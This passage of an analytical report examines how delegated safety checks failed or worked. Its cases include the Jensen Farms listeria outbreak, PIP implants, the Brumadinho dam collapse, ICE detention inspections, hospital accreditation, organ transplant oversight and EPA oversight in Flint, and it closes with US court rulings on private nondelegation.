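Meanwhile, the FAA had taken back one delegated task, issuing the final airworthiness certificate for each new aircraft. It began doing this itself for the MAX after the crashes and for the 787 in 2022. In 2025 it renewed Boeing's wider authority for three years, and that September it began letting Boeing issue the certificates again, in alternate weeks with FAA inspectors. The FAA could therefore credibly threaten to withdraw a task that its inspectors could do one aircraft at a time. Taking back the approval of an entire design would need many more engineers.

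### Jensen Farms: a hazard on the front page

Boeing's representatives did not share what they knew outside the company. At Jensen Farms, a family melon grower in Colorado, the auditor noted the hazard on the first page of his report but still gave the farm a score of 96 per cent.

No public body had formally delegated this check. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not regulate domestic third-party auditors, and it had issued guidance but no specific regulations for processing cantaloupes. Salon's *Food Facility Audits Largely Ignore FDA Guidance* (2012) reported that retailers required the audits and often relied on them to make sure that food was safe. The case is included here because the audited firm chose and paid its auditor, as is usual, and the public depended on a check that the FDA did not see.

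The House Energy and Commerce Committee's bipartisan *Report on the Investigation of the Outbreak of Listeria monocytogenes in Cantaloupe* (2012) traces how the farm's audit was delegated. A large retailer gave the farm's distributor a list of about ten acceptable auditors. The distributor passed the list to the farm, which chose Primus Labs, one of the country's largest food auditors. Primus subcontracted the work to a smaller company, Bio Food Safety.

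In August 2010 the president of Bio Food Safety, Jerry Walzel, audited the packing facility and gave it 95 per cent, a "superior" rating. He had worked for the farm as a consultant. According to the owners, they asked him afterwards how they could improve, and he warned that their cooling machine recirculated its water and could spread contamination. The owners replaced it with second-hand equipment that had been used for potatoes. They told the investigators that they did this to make their melons safer. They also stopped adding an antimicrobial, such as chlorine, to the washing water.

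James Dilorio, a different auditor from Bio Food Safety, visited for about four hours on 25 July 2011. The farm was again rated "superior", although he recorded three major deficiencies, including no hot water for washing hands, and noted on the front page that the farm put no antimicrobial solution in its washing water.

The outbreak began later that summer. FDA inspectors arrived unannounced on 10 September and took 39 samples, 13 of which contained listeria. The agency named the new equipment and the untreated water as probable causes. By January 2012 the outbreak had infected 146 people in 28 states and killed 30 of them, and one woman had miscarried.

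Walzel defended the score by explaining that Primus instructed its auditors to deduct points only for breaches of FDA regulations. The FDA had recommended an antimicrobial wash in non-binding guidance, so the farm lost no points for not using one. Walzel told the investigators that "guidelines are opinions" and "regulations are law". In his view, the FDA should have prohibited the sale of unsanitised cantaloupes. He said he could not remember whether he had given the farm any advice in 2010.

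Robert Stovicek, the president of Primus, said his company's job was to measure clients against the industry's baseline, not to raise it. He added that Primus lacked the expertise to decide which better practices the industry should adopt.

These defences are partly convincing. An auditor chosen by lot and paid by the state would have given much the same score under the same scoring rules. The case is strong evidence for the second failure mode, a standard that misses the hazard, and weaker evidence that the auditor was lenient because the farm was paying. The consulting is more troubling. An FDA official who was a former third-party auditor told the investigators that an auditor who gives such advice has an inherent conflict of interest. According to the owners, Walzel's advice also helped prompt the equipment change that made the melons dangerous.

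Each party could point to a check done by someone else. The owners said they had no concerns after the audits and the visits from their distributor and retailers' quality staff. One of the distributor's executives visited shortly before the 2011 audit but concentrated on paperwork. She and a colleague could not recall a retailer ever asking a grower to fix something after a passing grade. The FDA did not review the audits even when it investigated the outbreak. Dilorio's note about the water was accurate, but it did not reach anyone who would act on it.

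Primus carried out about 15,000 audits a year. In 2010, 98.7 per cent ended in a pass, which leaves roughly 195 failures. The low number of failures could reflect either good performance or lenient checking, as could the small number of organic certifiers that lost their accreditation.

### PIP: what the inspector did not have to open

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French breast implant manufacturer, filled many of its implants with industrial silicone instead of the medical gel it had declared. European law required manufacturers of such implants to get approval from a notified body, a private organisation that a member state designates to assess medical devices. The manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body. PIP chose TÜV Rheinland, a German inspection company.

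According to the 2017 judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland*, the company visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never examined PIP's business records or had the implants inspected. Purchase records or a test of the gel could have revealed the industrial silicone.

TÜV Rheinland replied that its task was to assess the manufacturer's quality system and design documents, and that PIP had deceived it. PIP's staff did hide the evidence before visits, and in 2013 a French court convicted the founder, Jean-Claude Mas, of aggravated fraud. The European court also accepted much of what TÜV Rheinland said about its duties. The directive then in force did not generally require notified bodies to make unannounced visits, examine devices or look at business records. They had to take further steps only if they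 had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. Whether the women could claim damages from TÜV Rheinland depended largely on national law.

A notified body that never checks the records will probably miss any such evidence in them. The rule required a closer inspection only when the body suspected a problem, but ordinary inspections were poorly suited to revealing one.

French health inspectors uncovered PIP's fraud in March 2010. By then, hundreds of thousands of women around the world had received its implants, which had a high risk of rupture. The French regulator had known that PIP held a valid certificate, but it could not learn anything about the gel from that.

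The PIP case shows two failures, poor access and a badly drawn scope. The payment conflict was also present, but the facts found by the court do not establish that it influenced the inspections, since an honest auditor who announced every visit could have missed the same fraud. The European Union later changed the rules on access in its 2017 regulation on medical devices, which requires notified bodies to make unannounced audits at least once every five years.

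### Brumadinho: signing against the numbers

Brazilian rules required an outside engineering firm to declare periodically whether a mining dam was stable, and the mine's owner sent the declaration to the National Mining Agency. Vale, one of the world's largest mining companies, owned a dam near the town of Brumadinho that held back waste from an iron ore mine. It hired the Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a German group separate from TÜV Rheinland, to assess the dam.

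The greatest danger to such a dam is liquefaction, in which wet material suddenly loses strength and starts to flow. Engineers express the margin against it as a factor of safety, the material's estimated strength divided by the load on it, so a value of 1.0 means there is no margin. TÜV SÜD's engineers calculated 1.09, although experts consulted by Vale had recommended at least 1.3. One engineer wrote to colleagues in May 2018 that the dam would not pass and that they could not sign, but TÜV SÜD signed declarations of stability that June and September.

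The dam collapsed on 25 January 2019 and killed 270 people, many of them Vale's own workers.

Makoto Namba, one of the engineers who signed, told police that a Vale manager had asked whether TÜV SÜD was going to sign the declaration. He said he took the question as pressure, with the contract at stake. TÜV SÜD also did consulting work for Vale. His account closely resembles the earlier example of an inspection firm that finds a serious defect.

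State prosecutors accused the two companies of working together to hide the dam's condition from the authorities. By their account, the mining agency knew only that it had a signed declaration. TÜV SÜD has maintained that the declaration complied with the law and technical standards of the time and that the company bears no legal responsibility for the collapse. Vale has denied knowing of an imminent danger. Specialists whom Vale's lawyers commissioned found that the dam gave no obvious warning before it failed, which partly supports the defence. But the engineers already knew from their calculations that the safety margin was thin.

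In January 2020 the prosecutors charged sixteen people with homicide, eleven from Vale and five from TÜV SÜD, and charged both companies with environmental crimes. The case later moved to the federal courts, which accepted new charges in January 2023. By January 2025, six years after the collapse, no criminal court had reached a verdict, so the prosecutors' allegation of joint concealment remained unproven. Vale, the dam's owner, agreed in 2021 to pay 37.7 billion reais (about $7 billion) in a settlement with the state of Minas Gerais and other public bodies, while victims' civil claims against TÜV SÜD, the auditor, continued in Germany.

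Of the four cases, Brumadinho provides the clearest evidence that letting a company choose and pay its auditor affected a decision. The engineers examined the right hazard and had enough access to calculate it, so more inspection visits or a longer checklist would have made little difference. An auditor whom Vale could not replace, or a duty to send the calculation itself to the mining agency, might have helped.

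### How far disasters can be generalised

Inquiries are good at explaining how checks fail. Without subpoenas, whistleblowers and police interviews, few outsiders would know that Boeing's representatives had seen the simulator result or that an engineer had said he could not sign for the dam, and statistics on pass rates could not have revealed either fact.

Case reports can't show how often delegated checks fail, because inquiries follow disasters and leave out the checks that worked. American aviation delegated heavily from 2010 to 2018, and in that period US airlines had one passenger death while operating more than ten million flights a year. In 2018, four US manufacturers approved about 94 per cent of the certification activities for their own aircraft. The airlines' safety record rules out the idea that delegated certification regularly produces dangerous aircraft, but it doesn't prove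 that delegation works, since pilots, maintenance and decades of older designs also contributed to it.

Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's staff drew on about 600,000 pages of records and naturally quoted the concerns that turned out to matter. Boeing's 1,500 representatives must have raised many others that colleagues were right to dismiss. The committee did not try to count how many questions like the one about a single sensor had led nowhere, and without that count readers cannot judge how unreasonable it was to dismiss that one.

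These inquiries also cannot establish that public inspectors would have done better. In two of the cases, public inspectors found problems that private ones had missed or marked as acceptable. The FDA found listeria at Jensen Farms, and French officials found the industrial gel at PIP. But both inspections came after evidence of harm had given officials a reason to look, which an auditor on a routine visit does not have.

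On 5 April 2010, an explosion killed 29 miners at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia, which government inspectors checked directly. Federal law requires them to inspect every underground coal mine in full at least four times a year, and they could order miners out of dangerous areas. They did not depend on the mine's owner, Massey Energy, for work. They had cited the mine many times but failed to make the company deal with the coal dust that fed the explosion. Massey's staff warned miners underground when inspectors arrived, much as PIP's staff prepared for announced visits. An independent panel that reviewed the government's performance concluded that timely enforcement would have reduced the chance of the explosion and might have prevented it.

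## Government audit reports on oversight by contractors, nonprofits and states

Audit offices can examine delegated oversight before anything has gone badly wrong. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) does this for the US Congress, and most federal departments have an inspector general, who can demand the department's records and publish criticism of it. Staff from these offices can watch an inspection, read the contract that governs it and compare two inspectors' reports on the same building. They are particularly good at finding what the responsible agency doesn't know about the contractor, nonprofit or state acting on its behalf.

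Government auditors find it much harder to show that delegation caused the problems, because the agency seldom runs a similar programme with its own staff. They also tend to investigate in response to complaints or requests from members of Congress, so the programmes they criticise are not a random sample. Immigration detention allows a partial comparison because two teams inspected the same facilities.

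### Two inspections of the same detention centres

At the end of fiscal year 2017, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) held about 35,000 people in 211 facilities that were subject to inspection. Many of these facilities were county jails, and private companies ran others. Since 2007, ICE had paid a private firm, the Nakamoto Group, to inspect about a hundred facilities a year. ICE's Office of Detention Oversight also inspected about thirty a year.

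The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general compared the two teams in *ICE's Inspections and Monitoring of Detention Facilities* (2018). Investigators accompanied each team on two inspections in 2017, read a sample of earlier reports and correction plans, and interviewed ICE officials. The sample of four inspections was small, and the investigators chose it by judgement.

The records of the 29 facilities that both teams inspected in fiscal year 2016 provide stronger evidence. Nakamoto checked 39 to 42 standards at each facility and reported 209 deficiencies in total. ICE's own office checked only 15 or 16 standards at each and reported 475, about six times as many per standard checked. That ratio may exaggerate the difference in thoroughness, since ICE's office concentrated on the standards that most affect health and rights, and the teams came at different times. But these factors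 probably can't explain a gap this large.

Nakamoto usually sent three to five inspectors for three days. In that time they had to check more than 650 items, interview 85 to 100 detainees and begin their report, a workload ICE had set in the contract. Some inspectors told the investigators that this was difficult. ICE's own office sent six or seven people, each responsible for two or three standards.

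Some Nakamoto inspectors looked at actual conditions, while others accepted brief answers from staff. One recorded that files contained the required identity documents without opening the files. The contract required private interviews, including with detainees who did not speak English, but the investigators saw only short conversations, mostly in groups and within earshot of facility staff. Inspectors chose whom to interview by asking who spoke English. At one facility, a Nakamoto inspector recorded on the second day of the inspection that the inspector general's complaints hotline could be reached, but telephone restrictions blocked calls to it until the third day.

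At least half of a typical team from ICE's office were contractors from another company, Creative Corrections, so these findings don't show that public employees inspect better than contractors. The office gave its teams clearer procedures and more time, and its managers regularly joined inspections.

Nakamoto reported to the ICE branch that ran detention, while the Office of Detention Oversight was in a separate part of ICE. Federal spending laws barred ICE from continuing to use a facility that failed two evaluations in a row, so strict inspections by Nakamoto could have deprived the detention branch of places it needed. The inspector general did not say that this influenced anyone, though ICE employees described Nakamoto's inspections as "very, very, very difficult to fail". The arrangement resembles the selection-and-payment conflict, although the jails themselves did not pay Nakamoto.

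ICE could have checked Nakamoto's inspections against its own office's reports but made little use of them. The investigators found no evidence that the detention branch had made a quality-assurance visit to a Nakamoto inspection in the previous four years. Officials said they lacked "the right tools" to evaluate the firm.

ICE often failed to act on the problems that inspectors found, so better inspections alone would not have been enough. After inspections by ICE's own office, field offices returned only 8 of 20 correction plans in 2015 and 12 of 25 in 2016. One facility, told to let detainees help one another with legal papers, replied that it "chooses not to change its policy". Six of the ten Nakamoto reports that the investigators reviewed listed at least one deficiency repeated from an earlier year. ICE also had monitors inside 54 facilities, but they depended on the field offices to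 enforce corrections.

ICE accepted all five of the inspector general's recommendations and promised to reconsider the contractor's workload, hire staff to check the contractor's inspections and require proof of corrections. Nakamoto's president defended the firm's work before a House subcommittee in 2019.

In a follow-up report that January, the inspector general found that ICE had recorded 14,003 deficiencies at 106 contract facilities between October 2015 and June 2018 but had imposed financial penalties only twice. The National Immigrant Justice Center's *DHS Investigates its Immigration Detention Inspections System and Concludes* notes that the centre and another advocacy group had published many similar findings in 2015, based on ICE's inspection records.

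### Deemed status and the hospitals that passed

A US hospital must meet federal health and safety requirements before Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people, will pay it. State inspectors can check the hospital, or the hospital can pay a private accreditor whose approval counts as proof of compliance. A hospital approved by an accreditor has deemed status. The largest accreditor is the Joint Commission, a nonprofit that accredited 82 per cent of Medicare hospitals in 2002.

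The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the responsible agency, checked these approvals through validation surveys. State inspectors visited a sample of accredited hospitals within 60 days of the accreditor's visit, and CMS compared the two sets of findings. GAO's *Medicare* (2004) analysed 500 such comparisons from fiscal years 2000 to 2002. State inspectors had found serious deficiencies, which substantially limit a hospital's ability to provide adequate care, at 157 hospitals. The Joint Commission had found no serious deficiencies at 123 of them. At one Alabama hospital, it missed exits without emergency lighting, as well as a fire alarm system and extinguishers that had not had their annual inspections.

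American Medical News (2004) reported that Dennis O'Leary, the Joint Commission's president, said the most important fact was that state inspectors had found the hospitals complying with 98 per cent of Medicare's requirements. O'Leary's figure came from the same inspections as GAO's.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements that hospitals met | About 10,760 of 11,000 requirements checked | 98% |
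| Disparity rate, the measure CMS used | 123 missed hospitals out of 500 inspected | 25% |
| Share of deficient hospitals that the accreditor missed | 123 missed hospitals out of 157 | 78% |

The 98 per cent figure describes the hospitals and can't be used to judge the accreditor, because state inspectors could have reported the same figure even if the Joint Commission had never inspected any of them.

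The disparity rate depends on both how many hospitals have serious deficiencies and how many of those the accreditor misses, so it can never exceed the share of hospitals with serious deficiencies. In an example from GAO, state inspectors found serious deficiencies at 14 of 79 sampled hospitals and the accreditor missed them all. The disparity rate would be only 18 per cent, below the 20 per cent at which CMS began a formal review. A CMS official told GAO that the agency had based the threshold on what it thought Congress would accept and had no empirical evidence for it.

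The third measure is the best test of whether an accreditor detects problems, but it also has limits. It leaves out problems that the Joint Commission found and hospitals corrected before state inspectors arrived. The Joint Commission objected to this, and GAO replied that it had not tried to assess the commission's overall performance. The commission also thought that some problems might have arisen between its visit and the state's. CMS had tried to allow for this by asking whether each deficiency had probably existed at the time of the commission's visit.

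The Joint Commission missed 81 per cent of the serious problems with buildings and fire safety and about 60 per cent of those with patient care, but only one of the ten that concerned medical staff. If payment by hospitals had made its inspectors generally lenient, the misses should have been more evenly spread, though ten cases are too few to settle the matter. A better explanation for the fire-safety failures is that the Joint Commission relied partly on hospitals' own assessments, while state agencies generally carried out a separate fire-safety inspection.

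The state inspectors were not a reliable yardstick either. They found serious deficiencies in more than 45 per cent of their hospital inspections in California, Illinois and Ohio, in less than 10 per cent in Florida and New York, and in none in Louisiana. Where state inspectors find no serious deficiencies, any accreditor looks perfect on the disparity rate, even if it has missed some.

### The backcheck that stopped

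In 2004, CMS could do little about these results. The Joint Commission's authority over hospitals came directly from an act of Congress, so CMS could not put the commission on probation or withdraw its approval, as it could with other accreditors. The commission's disparity rate exceeded 20 per cent in all three years GAO studied. CMS recommended that only qualified people, such as fire marshals and architects, carry out hospitals' fire-safety assessments. The Joint Commission replied that its existing, more general rule was sufficient, and CMS could not overrule it. GAO had asked Congress to consider giving CMS the same authority over the Joint Commission that it had over other accreditors, and Congress granted that authority in 2008.

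Even with the new authority, the average disparity rate across all approved hospital accreditors was 42 per cent in fiscal year 2019, according to CMS's *Medicare Program; Strengthening Oversight of Accrediting Organizations (AOs)* (2026). The rate was 19 per cent for hospices and 8 per cent for home health agencies. The home health rate may be lower partly because these agencies treat people in their own homes, so inspectors have no wards or fire exits to check. According to Plunkett's *2020 Report to Congress*, building and fire-safety problems were still the main ones that accreditors missed at hospitals and similar facilities.

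The increase from 25 to 42 per cent doesn't prove that accreditors became worse. The later measure covers several accreditors and counts an inspection against the accreditor if it missed even one serious deficiency. It also rests on about a hundred hospitals, so even if they were chosen at random, the true rate could easily be anywhere between 32 and 52 per cent.

CMS has had less information since then. It suspended validation surveys in March 2020 because of the pandemic and did none in fiscal year 2021, when 82 per cent of Medicare hospitals still had deemed status, according to CMS's *FY 2022 Report to Congress (RTC)* (2025). In June 2026, CMS said the suspension was continuing, so the disparity rates it cited were about seven years old.

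CMS had also scored accreditors on measures such as whether their letters contained the required information and whether their inspection schedules were accurate. Accreditors usually scored above 90 per cent. In 2020, CMS recognised that these measures were "administrative in nature" and did not assess how well accreditors judged compliance.

Payment was a separate concern because accreditors typically charge the facilities they inspect, and some also sell them consulting. GAO's *Hospital Accreditation* (2006) described a Joint Commission affiliate that had provided consulting to hospitals since 1986. In 2024, CMS proposed to bar accreditors from consulting for a facility before its first accreditation inspection or in the 12 months before a later one. Its June 2026 final rule contains provisions on conflicts of interest and takes effect in June 2027. Slater's *CMS Finalizes Accrediting Organization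 Standards* (2026) reported that CMS had also found accreditors warning facilities of on-site inspections. Medical Laboratory Observer's *CMS Administrator Dr. Mehmet Oz* reported that some facilities kept their accreditation after CMS had terminated them from Medicare.

Under the new rule, government inspectors will accompany accreditors on their visits and assess their work, according to CMS (2026). This avoids disputes over whether a problem arose between two visits and spares the hospital a second inspection. But accreditors who know that CMS is watching will probably work more carefully. GAO made this objection in 2004, when the Joint Commission tested a new inspection method with its own observers present. Direct observation can show whether accreditors are competent, but a second inspection is better at revealing how much effort they make when nobody is watching. Unannounced reinspections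 of even a small sample of hospitals would continue to provide that information.

### The organ transplant network

The organ transplant system is an example of oversight delegated to the only organization of its kind. A 1984 law required the federal government to contract with a private nonprofit to run a national transplant network. The United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS) held that contract from 1986. It kept the waiting list, matched organs to patients and reviewed complaints against the network's members, which included transplant hospitals and the regional nonprofits that recover organs from donors. Much of its money came from fees that hospitals paid for each patient added to the list, and many of the people who reviewed members' conduct worked for other members.

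In August 2022, the Senate Finance Committee published the findings of a bipartisan investigation. Its staff had obtained internal records, including files on more than a thousand complaints. They found that 249 transplant recipients had developed diseases from donated organs between 2008 and 2015, and that 70 of them had died. Surgeons performed more than 200,000 transplants in those years, so this happened in roughly one in a thousand. The committee's broader criticism was that UNOS seldom imposed serious penalties on the organisations that recovered organs, even when they made repeated errors.

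UNOS pointed out that the system had performed more than 41,000 transplants in 2021, a record. UNOS reviewed complaints but could not shut down an organ recovery organisation, because only CMS could withdraw certification. A third body, the Health Resources and Services Administration, supervised the UNOS contract.

For many years the US Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services lacked a good way to identify the worst-performing organ procurement organisations, because its measures relied on the organisations' own counts of potential donors. A 2020 rule replaced those counts with independent data on deaths. Under the rule, the lowest-ranked organisations were to lose certification in the review due in 2026.

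In 2023, Congress passed a law that removed an old limit on funding for the national organ transplant network and let the government divide the network's work among several contractors. The government then hired a separate contractor to support the network's board, which had previously overlapped with UNOS's board.

A federal investigation in 2025 worked much like a backcheck on the network's review of its members. The Health Resources and Services Administration examined 351 cases at a Kentucky organ recovery organisation in which relatives or donors had authorised donation but it had not gone ahead, and found concerning features in 103 of them. At least 28 patients might not have been dead when organ recovery began. The network's own review committee had earlier closed the matter without action. The findings show that the committee had missed or accepted serious problems, but they cannot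 provide a national error rate because the cases came from one organisation and included only donations that had stopped.

In September 2025, the Department of Health and Human Services moved to decertify a Miami organ recovery organisation, citing unsafe practices and years of poor performance. The department described this as the first decertification of such an organisation in the middle of a certification cycle.

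### State environmental agencies

Federal law sets national standards for air, drinking water and hazardous waste, but the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) authorises most states to issue permits, inspect facilities and punish violators. A state agency therefore answers to its own governor and legislature as well as to the EPA.

For a December 2011 report, *EPA Must Improve Oversight of State Enforcement*, the EPA's inspector general compared states' enforcement records under three federal laws and investigated several states more closely. Many states missed national goals for inspections and penalties, and the gap between the best and worst performers was almost 50 percentage points. In Louisiana, one of the weakest performers, the auditors heard the poor results blamed on too few resources, natural disasters and a culture that expected the state agency to protect industry.

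Unlike private auditors, state agencies don't depend on fees from the factories they inspect. But a factory may employ many of a governor's voters, and a state can compete for investment by enforcing the law leniently. The inspector general thought the EPA had made the variation in state enforcement worse, because its ten regional offices applied different expectations. He recommended managing enforcement staff as one national workforce.

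The same inspector general's office examined the subject again after the water crisis in Flint, Michigan. In April 2014, the city began taking its drinking water from the Flint River. The state agency did not require the city to add chemicals that prevent pipes from corroding, and lead entered the water. In February 2015, a state official told the EPA that Flint had a programme to control corrosion, but in April the state acknowledged that the city did not have one.

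The EPA's inspector general concluded in 2016 that the agency had enough information and authority to issue an emergency order in June 2015, but it did not issue one until January 2016. Regional officials had believed that they could not legally intervene because the state was already taking action. The second failure in Flint was therefore that the EPA waited for the state, to which it had delegated oversight, even after learning that the state had been wrong.

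The 2018 report *Management Weaknesses Delayed Response to Flint Water Crisis* found that the EPA's regional office had lacked procedures for assessing the risk and deciding when to step in. The EPA agreed with all nine recommendations. The agency still had expertise after delegating oversight. Some of its staff had understood the danger early, and one had written a detailed internal memo about it, but they could not get a quick decision.

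### Who checks the nursing-home inspectors?

The state agencies that check the Joint Commission's work also inspect nursing homes on behalf of CMS. Federal inspectors check the states' inspections by visiting some of the same homes soon afterwards.

GAO reported in 2008 that in about 15 per cent of these federal inspections from fiscal years 2002 to 2007, the state had missed at least one deficiency that had caused actual harm or put residents in immediate jeopardy. In about 70 per cent, the state had missed at least one with the potential for more than minimal harm. CMS endorsed GAO's recommendations for better monitoring.

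The 15 per cent figure for nursing homes is a share of all homes that federal inspectors revisited, so it is more comparable to the Joint Commission's 25 per cent disparity rate than to its 78 per cent figure. Even the closer comparison is rough, because the standards differ and GAO defined the most serious nursing-home problems more narrowly. The two studies therefore provide no good evidence that state inspectors are generally better or worse than private accreditors.

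Low staffing affected the states' work too. In 2023, the majority staff of the Senate Special Committee on Aging reported that about thirty states had vacancies in at least a fifth of their nursing-home inspector posts. In 2022, the health department's inspector general found that more than half of the states had repeatedly failed to meet federal requirements for nursing-home inspections between 2015 and 2018. CMS usually asked for a correction plan and rarely imposed a formal sanction.

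### Why agencies seldom take the work back

Each of these federal agencies could in principle take work away from a delegate, but doing so is usually the harshest sanction available and often the least practical.

For hospitals, the main obstacle to withdrawing an accreditor's approval is the number of inspections that state agencies would have to take on. In fiscal year 2021, the Joint Commission accredited 2,922 of the 3,509 hospitals with deemed status. If CMS withdrew the Commission's approval and no other accreditor took over, state agencies would have to inspect about 970 more hospitals a year on a three-year cycle. In 2019, they carried out 119 hospital validation surveys, and many of these agencies could not fill their nursing-home posts. Withdrawal would also make payment uncertain for hospitals that had done nothing wrong.

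In 2025, CMS renewed its approval of the Joint Commission's hospital programme until July 2030 (CMS, *Medicare and Medicaid Programs; Application From The Joint Commission*, 2025). The agency had no recent validation surveys that it could have used to defend a refusal.

The EPA would face similar problems if it took over a state's programme. It would need to hire permit writers and inspectors, perhaps without extra money from Congress, and persuade local firms and politicians to accept them. Formally withdrawing a state's authority can take years. By the early 2020s, the EPA had never forced a state to give up its clean-water permit programme, although citizens' groups had petitioned it many times to do so.

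A state agency that knows this will discount the threat of withdrawal. Suppose it would pay $10 million to avoid losing a programme, but thinks there is only a one-in-a-hundred chance that poor enforcement will lead to withdrawal. Avoiding that risk is then worth $100,000 to the agency, less than the cost of hiring one or two inspectors for a year. Repeated warnings may weaken the threat further, because each one that isn't carried out is evidence that the next won't be either.

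A threat to withdraw approval from a state programme can work when the federal agency is able to carry it out. In April 2022, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) proposed to revoke its final approval of Arizona's workplace safety programme because the state had been slow to adopt federal standards. Revocation would have let federal inspectors enforce the law in Arizona alongside the state's own. Arizona adopted the missing standards and changed its procedures, and OSHA dropped the proposal in February 2023. This is only one case, but the sanction was limited, since federal inspectors could have begun work without replacing the whole state programme.

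Smaller sanctions are more credible. CMS can remove one hospital's deemed status and put it under state inspection. It did this to a California hospital in 2000 after finding that the hospital had no system for ensuring that instruments were sterile. CMS will also require accreditors that perform badly to publish correction plans. This requires little of CMS, but its effect will depend on whether hospitals, insurers or patients prefer a strict accreditor.

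### What contractors, nonprofits and states have in common

The table sets the audit findings against the six failure modes described earlier.

| Failure mode | Detention contractor | Hospital accreditor and transplant network | State agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment or selection conflict | The branch that ran detention hired the inspector | Fees from members or inspected hospitals; some accreditors also sold consulting | No inspection contract to lose, but pressure to protect local industry |
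| Scope or standard | More than 650 items in three days | Hospitals partly assessed their own fire safety | Michigan did not require corrosion control in Flint |
| Access | Advance notice and no private interviews | Advance notice of some inspections | Not a main finding |
| Agency's expertise | No means of evaluating the contractor | Scores based on paperwork | EPA experts saw the danger in Flint, but managers acted late |
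| Hard to replace | Less of a problem, since ICE could hire another firm | One dominant accreditor and, until 2023, a law requiring one network contractor | Only federal staff could take over |
| Split responsibility | Contractor, field offices and facilities | One body reviewed transplant members and another could remove them | The EPA waited for Michigan |

Responsibility was split and agency supervision was weak in all three cases. ICE did not check its contractor's inspections, CMS scored accreditors on their letters, and the EPA lacked a procedure for intervening in Flint. The agencies kept the legal duty to oversee their delegates but had not built a reliable way to do it.

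Other problems depend more on the type of delegate. ICE wrote the contract that set the contractor's workload and could have changed it. Among accreditors, one problem was selling consulting to the organisations they inspected. State agencies answer to elected state officials, who may want weaker enforcement than national law requires. Changing who pays for inspections would therefore do little to improve a state agency's oversight, and rebidding a contract is unlikely to help much when the delegate has no competitors.

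The audited programmes also differed from the cases in the disaster inquiries in that the government often already had the evidence. Boeing's representatives had kept the simulator result inside the company, but ICE's own office had recorded 475 deficiencies, CMS had years of disparity rates, and an EPA employee had described the danger in Flint in writing. Another report would have added little unless it reached an official with both the authority to act and a duty to explain any failure to act.

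## Court rulings on who must answer

Audit offices can publish criticism, but they can't make anyone pay a victim, hand over a report or give up a power, as courts sometimes can. Court rulings are good evidence of who is legally answerable, but not of whether oversight improved, because judges decide individual disputes and don't check later for defects. Many claims also settle before a judge rules on who was at fault.

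### May a private body hold public power?

American courts apply a rule called the private nondelegation doctrine, which bars government from giving private parties the power to govern. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let some coal producers set maximum hours and minimum wages for the rest of their industry. Congress then passed a law that gave the industry less power. Boards of coal companies proposed minimum prices, and a government agency could approve, reject or change them. The court upheld this arrangement in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940). Since then, courts have usually asked whether a public agency keeps the final say.

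The leading modern application is the Supreme Court's *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The Federal Communications Commission makes telecoms carriers pay into a fund that subsidises service for people who would otherwise lack it, mainly in rural areas. A private nonprofit forecasts the fund's costs and adds up the carriers' expected revenues, and the Commission uses both figures to set the charge. The challengers argued the nonprofit was really in control, but the court disagreed because the Commission appoints the nonprofit's board, approves its budget, writes the rules it must follow and can revise its forecasts.

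The challengers also argued that the Commission rubber-stamped the forecasts. The Supreme Court replied that it did not matter how often the Commission changed them, as long as none could take effect without its approval. The Court added that a low rate of changes is hard to interpret, because the Commission might be inattentive, might settle disagreements informally beforehand, or might have left the nonprofit too little discretion for disputes to arise. That is a fair point about the evidence, but under this test an agency can satisfy the Constitution without reading what its delegate sends.

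An older hospital case shows that legal control over an accreditor may not give the government much actual control. In *Cospito v. Heckler* (1984), patients at a New Jersey psychiatric hospital had lost federal benefits after the Joint Commission withdrew the hospital's accreditation. A federal appeals court found no improper delegation, because a public official could review the accreditor's decisions. Twenty years later, GAO reported that the official's department could not even put the accreditor on probation.

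Judges disagree most about delegates that can punish. In 2020, Congress empowered a private corporation, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, to write and enforce national rules for thoroughbred racing under the Federal Trade Commission. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, struck the law down in 2022 because the Commission had too little power over the rules. Congress then let the Commission change the rules. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit accepted that amendment but objected to how the law was enforced. 600 Camp's *Off to the Races* quotes the court's reason, which was that the private enforcers were not subordinate to the Commission. They could issue subpoenas, search premises, and fine or suspend people, and the Commission could step in only later.

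The Sixth Circuit, which covers Kentucky and Ohio, had upheld the amended law in 2023, reasoning that the Commission could control enforcement by rewriting the enforcement rules and reviewing penalties. After *Consumers' Research*, the Supreme Court told the appeals courts to reconsider. The Sixth Circuit upheld the law again in December 2025. The Fifth Circuit reissued its earlier decision in June 2026, calling the arrangement "a radical delegation", according to The Racing Biz's *Fifth Circuit strikes down HISA*. Mondaq's *HISA Federal Litigation Update* described the law as still in effect in mid-2026, although an injunction blocked its enforcement in Louisiana and a third appeals court had yet to rule again. Racing interests have asked the Supreme Court to take up the dispute, and their petition was pending on 12 September, according to the Supreme Court Report, a docket-tracking website.

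Timing also decided a case about the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that polices American stockbrokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission. FINRA wanted to expel the firm Alpine Securities through a fast procedure. Stradley Ronon's *D.C. Circuit Ruling* explains that in November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington held that FINRA could not do so until the Commission had reviewed the merits or Alpine's time to ask for review had run out. Otherwise, an expelled broker could go out of business before the review began. One judge would have gone further, objecting that FINRA also investigates and prosecutes without the Commission's control.

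The ruling was preliminary and narrow. The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal in June 2025. Venable's *Supreme Court Denies Certiorari to Decide FINRA Authority* (2025) notes that this left FINRA's structure intact but open to later challenges. In April 2026 a trial judge dismissed Alpine's whole complaint, according to AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*. She held that FINRA is a private entity, so the President does not have to appoint its officers. She also found that she lacked jurisdiction over Alpine's claim to a jury trial, which belonged in an appeals court.

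Most of the people who brought these cases had to pay the charge or obey the rules. The doctrine gives them some protection from an overly harsh delegate, but it does little for people endangered by a lenient one, because an inspector who only writes reports and passes everybody exercises no power that a court would need to take away.

### Can injured people sue the checker?

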